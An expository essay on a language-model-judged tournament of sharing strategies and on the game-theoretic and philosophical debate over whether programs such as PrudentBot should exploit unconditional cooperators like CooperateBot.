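The initial tournament had nine strategies. Generous is CooperateBot under another name, and Selfish is DefectBot.

| | Strategy | Shares with | Score |
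|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirror | recipients that would share with it | 59.055 |
| 2 | Cooperation coalition | cooperative recipients, unless they are also generous to selfish ones | 59.005 |
| 3 | Chivalry | recipients that would share with Generous | 57.651 |
| 4 | Conditional cooperator | recipients that share with other conditional cooperators but not with non-reciprocators | 56.298 |
| 5 | Anti-exploiter | recipients that seem kind or cooperative | 55.621 |
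| 6 | Universalizability | recipients whose copies would share with each other | 55.621 |
| 7 | Intelligence | recipients whose decisions depend on the other strategy in a complex way | 52.864 |
| 8 | Generous | everyone | 48.076 |
| 9 | Selfish | no one | 40.432 |

The next table gives the decisions behind these scores. As dictator, each strategy shares with every recipient that the second column leaves out.

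| Strategy | Takes from | Strategies that take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Selfish | Selfish |
| Cooperation coalition | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | Chivalry, Selfish |
| Chivalry | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | Cooperation coalition, Selfish |
| Conditional cooperator | Generous, Selfish | Chivalry, Selfish |
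| Anti-exploiter | Selfish | Cooperation coalition, Selfish |
| Universalizability | Selfish | Cooperation coalition, Selfish |
| Intelligence | Generous, Selfish | Cooperation coalition, Chivalry, Selfish |
| Generous | no one | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish |
| Selfish | everyone, including its own copy | everyone except Generous |

The top three are the only strategies that share with at least one recipient but never with one that takes from them. They are also the only ones that are not weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy, or a mixture of other strategies, does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one.

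### Mirror and FairBot

Mirror behaves like FairBot, but its rule lacks the proof search that makes two FairBots cooperate. Whether two copies of Mirror share or take therefore depends on the judge.

Glass publishes one case in which Claude had to decide what copies of Mirror would do to each other. Claude reasoned that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate when they meet, so it decided that the copies would share. Glass defends this as what whoever wrote the strategy probably intended. That seems reasonable, but it means Mirror's success partly reflects how language models interpret such texts.

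The choice of model made little difference to the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The five disputed decisions were all borderline and mostly concerned how a strategy treats third parties. But a single decision changes a score by at least 0.68, much more than Mirror's winning margin of 0.05.

### What it cost to exploit Generous

In the decision table, comparing Mirror with Conditional cooperator shows the effect of exploiting a CooperateBot instead of sparing it. The two differ in only two of the decisions that affect their scores. Conditional cooperator takes from Generous, which raises its score by 0.68. Chivalry therefore takes from Conditional cooperator, which lowers Conditional cooperator's score by 3.43. Together, these decisions account for the whole difference of 2.76 between Mirror's score and Conditional cooperator's.

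Conditional cooperator is the closest of the nine to PrudentBot. It differs only in sharing with Chivalry even though Chivalry takes from it. PrudentBot would have taken in return and recovered 0.68, but would still have finished behind Mirror.

Glass calls strategies like Chivalry protectors, and calculates when exploitation is still worthwhile despite them. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each cooperator it exploits and loses 3.43 for each protector, so it gains overall only if there are more than 5.07 exploited cooperators per protector. This assumes that the exploiter keeps sharing with protectors. One that also takes from them loses only 2.76 per protector, which lowers the ratio to 4.07. EBot and PrudentBot differed in the same way when they met TitForTatBots, which follow the same rule as Chivalry. With the usual payoffs, the two ratios would be 2 and 1.

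Cooperation coalition also exploits Generous and loses Chivalry's share, yet it scored almost as well as Mirror. It takes from five strategies with which Mirror shares, saving 0.68 each time. Chivalry takes in return, but the other four (Generous, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence) go on sharing with it. Most of its gain therefore came from strategies whose conditions for sharing failed to rule it out.

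### Punishing or protecting unconditional cooperators

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry respond to the same weakness, the neutral drift of unconditional cooperators that opens a population to defectors.

Cooperation coalition deals with this by punishing the unconditional cooperators. Glass proves that one such punisher among conditional cooperators that all share with one another and with Generous is enough to put Generous at least 3.43 behind the rest. PrudentBot has the same effect on CooperateBots in Garrabrant's model. Chivalry instead lets unconditional cooperators remain in the population, protected by strategies that refuse to cooperate with their exploiters.

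Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition because Cooperation coalition would take from Generous, and Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry because it counts Chivalry as too generous. Together they earn 8.22 per meeting, when they would have earned 13.74 by sharing with each other. Both strategies share with cooperators and take from defectors, so the whole loss comes from their disagreement about how to treat Generous.

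Glass's formal definitions don't quite fit this dispute. A strategy counts as an exploiter if it takes from any strategy that shares with it, and a proper punisher must take from every exploiter. By that standard, Cooperation coalition is an exploiter and should take from its own copy, but in practice it makes an exception for strategies that exploit only the overly generous. The proof about Generous still holds, because it needs only a strategy that takes from Generous and shares with the conditional cooperators.

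### Two stable outcomes

Glass also studies how the strategies' shares of a population change under selection. At each step, a strategy's new share is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its average payoff in the current population and β is the strength of selection. 2,000 random starting populations led to two stable outcomes when β = 20.

| Outcome | Starting points | Final population |
|---|---|---|
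| Enforcement | 79.6% | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, one third each |
| Protection | 20.4% | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each |

The CooperateBots almost disappear in the first outcome and survive in the second. Total welfare differs by only 0.3%, because in both nearly all players share with each other.

A population's outcome depends mostly on the starting shares of the two rival strategies. Chivalry's starting share must exceed roughly 10% plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's. If Cooperation coalition starts at 10%, for example, Chivalry needs about 23%.

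Chivalry needs this advantage because the first step of selection is so strong. When all nine strategies are equally common, Cooperation coalition earns 0.15 more than Chivalry on average. With β = 20, that makes Cooperation coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step, and too few protectors remain to punish it. Under weaker selection, at β = 5, the population that starts with equal shares also ends up mostly Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator.

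In the enforcement outcome, the three strategies each get a third because they all share with one another and so earn the same, and the formula gives equal shares to equal earners. In a finite population without this rule, their shares would drift. The equal thirds therefore don't show that the strategies are equally good in general.

For protection to be stable, Glass calculates, a share must also be worth more than four times what the giver loses, which requires an endowment above 25.6 units. With the usual payoffs, the ratio is 2, so only enforcement would be stable and the CooperateBots would not survive.

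### The best strategy for total welfare

Glass tests whether someone who cares equally about everyone's payoff should submit Generous, which might seem the obvious choice. The test assumes that all such people submit the same strategy, while self-interested and mixed players adapt to it. The group's choice then also affects matches between other players, because it changes what those players submit.

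Cooperation coalition gave the highest total welfare for every group size tested, from 5% to 50% of the population. Generous came eighth of nine, ahead of Selfish only, because self-interested players responded with strategies that exploited it.

This is good evidence that altruists should make their sharing conditional, but very weak evidence that they should exploit unconditional cooperators. Mirror takes only from Selfish, yet both it and Chivalry scored within 0.001 of Cooperation coalition, on a scale where universal sharing is worth 6.87.

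Altruists also change which outcomes are stable. When about 11% of authors care only about total welfare and choose individually, the protection outcome disappears. Total welfare barely changes, so these authors lose very little, but the CooperateBots drop out of the population.

### How much depends on the pool and the payoffs

Mirror's victory is fragile. The table below recalculates the scores of the top four under three changes, leaving all other decisions as they were.

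| Strategy | Original | Without Chivalry | With a second Generous | With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | **59.06** | 52.19 | 65.92 | 17 |
| Cooperation coalition | 59.01 | **54.89** | **66.55** | **20** |
| Chivalry | 57.65 | – | 64.52 | 18 |
| Conditional cooperator | 56.30 | 52.86 | 63.84 | 16 |

Any one of the changes puts Cooperation coalition first, as does reducing the endowment from 60 to 56 units. With the usual payoffs, even Selfish beats Generous, by 11 to 10. The tournament therefore can't establish that the generous design beats the exploiting one. It does show that one protector can cancel the gain from one CooperateBot, which also holds for Mirror and Conditional cooperator under the usual payoffs.

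With only nine strategies, the pool also lacks some obvious challengers, such as one like Quinn's 2013 entry, which cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. Chivalry would share with such a strategy and get nothing back. Glass acknowledges that results of this kind hold only for a particular pool.

There is also no penalty for length. The nine texts run to about 500 words: Generous has 3 words, Chivalry about 35, Mirror about 60, Conditional cooperator about 65 and Cooperation coalition about 120. Any penalty per word would widen Mirror's lead over Cooperation coalition. A penalty above roughly 0.06 per word would put Chivalry ahead of Mirror, and Generous would need a penalty of almost 0.2 per word to overtake Mirror. These figures are rough, because Mirror's rule fits in one 17-word sentence and much of its text explains that rule.

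A penalty for length would matter more in the enforcement outcome, where the three surviving strategies earn exactly the same. Even a tiny penalty would favour Mirror over the two strategies that exploit Generous. As those two became rarer, Generous could return because it is even shorter than Mirror, and this could start a cycle like the one in Garrabrant's model.

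## Arguments about whether exploiting an unconditional cooperator is desirable

How much a program gains by exploiting CooperateBots depends on which other programs it meets. Whether it should exploit them is also a moral question, which philosophers were arguing about in the 1980s, long before anyone wrote FairBot or PrudentBot.

### Exploiting bad play

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) objected to theories in which a rational player assumes that opponents reason the same way. Such a player is like a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. Binmore concluded that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." On this view, FairBot makes a mistake when it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, because it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

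The principle alone doesn't lead to PrudentBot. As Barasz and colleagues note, Binmore also thought that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, and a player who accepts both opinions would submit DefectBot. Bridge is also zero-sum, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma. When PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot instead of cooperating, it gains 1 and CooperateBot loses 2.

CooperateBot doesn't obviously play badly, since no program earns more than it does in a population of FairBots. It becomes a bad choice only when other players submit programs that exploit it, so the first player to submit such a program can't justify the exploitation by saying that CooperateBot was already a mistake.

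### The common cold

Barasz and colleagues defend exploitation differently, suggesting that people dislike it because they picture CooperateBot as a trusting person, although many things that behave like CooperateBot aren't agents in any ordinary sense.

Their example is someone with a cold, who would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. With the usual numbers, and the person's payoff first, the game looks like this:

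| | Virus stays mild | Virus becomes severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes out** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Person stays at home** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The virus is very unlikely to mutate in this way, whatever the person does, so it counts as a CooperateBot. A person who followed FairBot's rule would infect friends to repay the virus for staying mild, which is absurd. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they argue that almost anything with signs of goal-directed behaviour, from a virus to a government, could count as a CooperateBot in a suitably imagined dilemma. In the forum post that announced the paper, co-author Patrick LaVictoire warns against designing an agent that makes concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

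This is a good objection to following FairBot's rule in the wider world, where an agent has to work out which things are players. But the rules of the open-source game guarantee that every opponent is a program that some player submitted.

### A program that acts for a person

The example doesn't carry over well to a CooperateBot that plays for a person. Going out with a cold harms the person's friends, which probably explains much of the reluctance to "cooperate" with the virus. Cooperating with CooperateBot harms no third party and only leaves the player with 2 instead of 3. Hardly anyone cares how a cold virus fares, whereas CooperateBot's payoff goes to whoever submitted it. The virus also loses nothing by staying mild because, as Barasz and colleagues explain in a footnote, making the host sicker generally gives it fewer chances to spread.

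According to another footnote, two changes would alter their view of the virus, and both considerations apply far more to human beings. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. CooperateBot can't predict anything, but its author can. One 2013 entrant submitted it expecting clever programs to cooperate with it.

The other change is that people might care about the virus about as much as they care about their healthy friends. This would change the payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual numbers, less concern than that is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a player values each point of the opponent's payoff at w points of their own. Cooperating with CooperateBot is then worth 2 + 2w, while exploiting it is worth 3, so the player should cooperate if w is above one half.

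The case for exploiting CooperateBot therefore assumes that the player cares less than half as much about the other person's payoff as about their own. That assumption is reasonable for someone trying to win a tournament, but it can't settle whether exploitation is desirable, because that depends largely on how much the other person's payoff should count.

### The case against exploitation

Exploitation destroys value. FairBot and CooperateBot earn 4 between them, while PrudentBot and CooperateBot earn only 3.

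The loss also falls on the most cooperative program, since CooperateBot gets 0 from PrudentBot while DefectBot gets 1. This gives players who can't write anything complicated a reason to submit DefectBot. At least one 2013 entrant found the more complex designs too hard to write. In a population of FairBots and PrudentBots, CooperateBot earns more than DefectBot only if PrudentBots are in the minority.

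Exploiters might also deserve to lose the cooperation of others. TitForTatBot and Glass's Chivalry both defect against programs that exploit unconditional cooperators. Anyone who defends PrudentBot is poorly placed to object, because PrudentBot's move also depends on how its opponent treats a third program.

Still, a program that punishes exploiters doesn't show that exploitation is wrong, since TrollBot punishes programs for defecting against DefectBot. TitForTatBot's defections are better justified, since they respond to harm done to a cooperator.

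Protecting CooperateBots can also lower the total payoff. When TitForTatBot and PrudentBot defect against each other, they earn 2 between them instead of 4, a loss twice as large as when PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot. Protection therefore raises the total payoff only if it deters enough players from submitting exploiters or keeps exploiters from spreading.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperator and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

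In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people who pursue their own interests have reason to act morally. His theory relies on a player called a constrained maximizer or conditional cooperator. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson sided with Gauthier against the standard theory of rational choice, but preferred a player called the reciprocal cooperator. Danielson wrote such players as programs and ran them in tournaments. As in the open-source game, the players meet once and can read each other's strategies.

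The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the two rules roughly as follows:

- **Conditional cooperator:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did. Otherwise defect.
- **Reciprocal cooperator:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did *and would defect if you didn't*. Otherwise defect.

An opponent can respond to a player's move in four ways, which lead to these payoffs:

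| The opponent | Conditional cooperator earns | Reciprocal cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| always defects | 1 | 1 |
| makes the same move as the player | 2 | 2 |
| makes the opposite move | 3 | 3 |

The two rules differ only against an opponent that always cooperates. Even Gauthier's rule allows some exploitation, because a conditional cooperator defects against an opponent that cooperates only with defectors.

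These definitions don't determine what a player does against a copy of itself, so Danielson wrote approximations that cooperate with their copies. The two types also cooperate with each other, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. PrudentBot's second check differs slightly from Danielson's. Danielson's check depends on what the opponent would do if the player itself defected, while PrudentBot's depends on what the opponent would do against DefectBot. One of the forum rules written to work without DefectBot is close to Danielson's wording, and FairBot doesn't cooperate with it.

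*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) describes a dispute between Gauthier and Danielson. Gauthier believed that rationality and morality coincide in the conditional cooperator, since it serves the common good by seeking its own profit. Danielson objected that rationality requires a player to cooperate with those who would otherwise defect, but gives it no reason to cooperate with those who will cooperate anyway.

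Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at an adequate price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains. This analogy makes the exploitation look milder than it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A buyer who overpays may still be better off than without the goods, but CooperateBot gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both programs defected. A closer analogy would be a merchant who takes the money and hands over an empty box unless the buyer looks inside.

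According to Philipps, Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". The charge fits Gauthier's theory, which is meant to avoid the danger of exploitation, because the reciprocal cooperator exploits anyone trusting enough to allow it. In *Moral Artifice* (1988), a reply to Danielson and two other reviewers, Gauthier quotes one of them, Annette Baier, as agreeing that moralities based on kinship and affection carry this danger.

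Gauthier's definition of conditional cooperators may be even more generous than the dispute suggests. Sobel (1996) points out in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* that the definition doesn't necessarily require them to exclude "straight maximizers", who always pursue their own gain, from the benefits of cooperation. FairBot is stricter because it never cooperates with a defector.

### Does sparing CooperateBots help defectors?

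Danielson titled a chapter "A moral monster?" and answered Gauthier on moral grounds. As Philipps summarises the argument, conditional cooperators indirectly support straightforward maximizers, because they support the unconditional cooperators that maximizers prey on. In a society of reciprocal cooperators, both the unconditional cooperators and the maximizers would disappear. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in the fields to starve the foxes, an example credited to Gauthier.

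The argument depends on CooperateBots later becoming rarer, which would hurt defectors. When PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot, DefectBot still earns 3 from every CooperateBot it meets. In a single tournament, CooperateBots never become rarer, because nobody changes programs in response to the results.

Even in a population that does change, the benefit of exploiting CooperateBots may be small. When checking doesn't lower a program's payoff, drift among FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots leaves a population of 100 in universal defection only about 2% of the time. Universal defection lowers everyone's payoff by 1, so preventing it would raise the long-run average payoff by about 0.02. The argument is much stronger when checking does lower a program's payoff, because universal defection is then the only stable state in a population without PrudentBots.

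The case for exploitation also depends on what the programmers of CooperateBots do next. If they switch to FairBot, the population becomes safer. If they conclude that cooperation doesn't benefit them and switch to DefectBot, exploitation has created the defectors it was supposed to prevent. Protecting CooperateBots can sometimes prevent a collapse too, but by Glass's calculations protection isn't stable with the usual payoffs.

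Philipps objects to the argument on moral grounds, whatever its effects, because applied to people it means eliminating the weak so that the wicked have nobody to prey on. Philipps's harshest example is removing asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. Philipps writes that a state that reasoned like this would have given up as a moral entity.

The objection is strong when the "types" in a population are people, but weaker when they are programs. An author can replace CooperateBot with FairBot, which removes a program without removing a person. But exploitation still teaches the author to switch by making them lose. If the aim is only to make CooperateBots rarer, giving their authors a working copy of FairBot would be kinder and might work just as well.

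Philipps also discusses a related defence of exploitation from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century case for usury. Bentham argued that usurers, like pike among carp, benefit society by shaking people out of their sluggishness and teaching them to look after themselves. His book helped German liberals abolish criminal punishment for usury, and the original criminal code of 1871 didn't mention usury, but the law soon changed again. For programs, Bentham's argument has the same weakness as Danielson's, since the victims may learn to defect.

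### Three standards

"Socially desirable" can mean at least three different things, and FairBot isn't better than PrudentBot on all of them.

| Standard | Better program | What the ranking depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff in one encounter | FairBot | the payoffs |
| Best long-run effect on the population | PrudentBot if checking has a cost; little difference if it is free | which other programs are present, and how players respond to losses |
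| Fair treatment of the naive party | FairBot | how much risk the naive player knowingly accepted |

One argument against exploiting CooperateBot is that it lowers the total payoff of the encounter. FairBot and CooperateBot earn 4 together, while PrudentBot and CooperateBot earn 3. FairBot and PrudentBot produce the same totals as each other against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. But this standard also counts against FairBot when it defects against DefectBot. The two earn 2 together, and they would earn 3 if CooperateBot took FairBot's place. Refusing to be cheated therefore lowers the total by 1, as much as exploiting a cooperator does. Someone who approves of FairBot's self-defence but not of PrudentBot's exploitation needs a reason other than the total payoff.

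The ranking can also reverse in other versions of the game. If a player earned 5 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two players would earn a total of 5 from exploitation and only 4 from mutual cooperation.

The long-run effect on the population favours PrudentBot when CooperateBots would otherwise spread and let defectors in. PrudentBot doesn't raise payoffs while cooperation lasts, since everyone in Garrabrant's cooperative mixture earns only what FairBots alone would earn. Its advantage can disappear if there are many protectors, because PrudentBots and protectors defect against each other. Glass's welfare ranking favours exploitation only by a negligible margin.

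One argument against exploiting CooperateBot is that it is unfair. FairBot and CooperateBot get equal payoffs, whereas PrudentBot gets a payoff of 3 and leaves CooperateBot with less than it would have got from mutual defection. The best defence of PrudentBot is that CooperateBot's author knew the rules and accepted the risk. That may excuse the exploitation, but it doesn't make it fairer than cooperation. The defence also fits an author who chose CooperateBot as a gamble better than one who couldn't manage anything else. Both would submit the same code, so PrudentBot can't tell them apart.

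When checking lowers a player's payoff, CooperateBots can be accused of unfairness too, because they free ride on other players' checking. But PrudentBot's penalty is far out of proportion in any single encounter. If checking lowers FairBot's payoff by 0.1, CooperateBot saves 0.1 by not checking and loses 2 when it meets a PrudentBot. In Garrabrant's mixture, this happens in 5% of encounters, so the average loss is also 0.1 and cancels the saving. Over many games, that is a fair penalty for free riding. In a one-shot game, the few CooperateBots that meet a PrudentBot lose twenty times what they saved, and the rest lose nothing.
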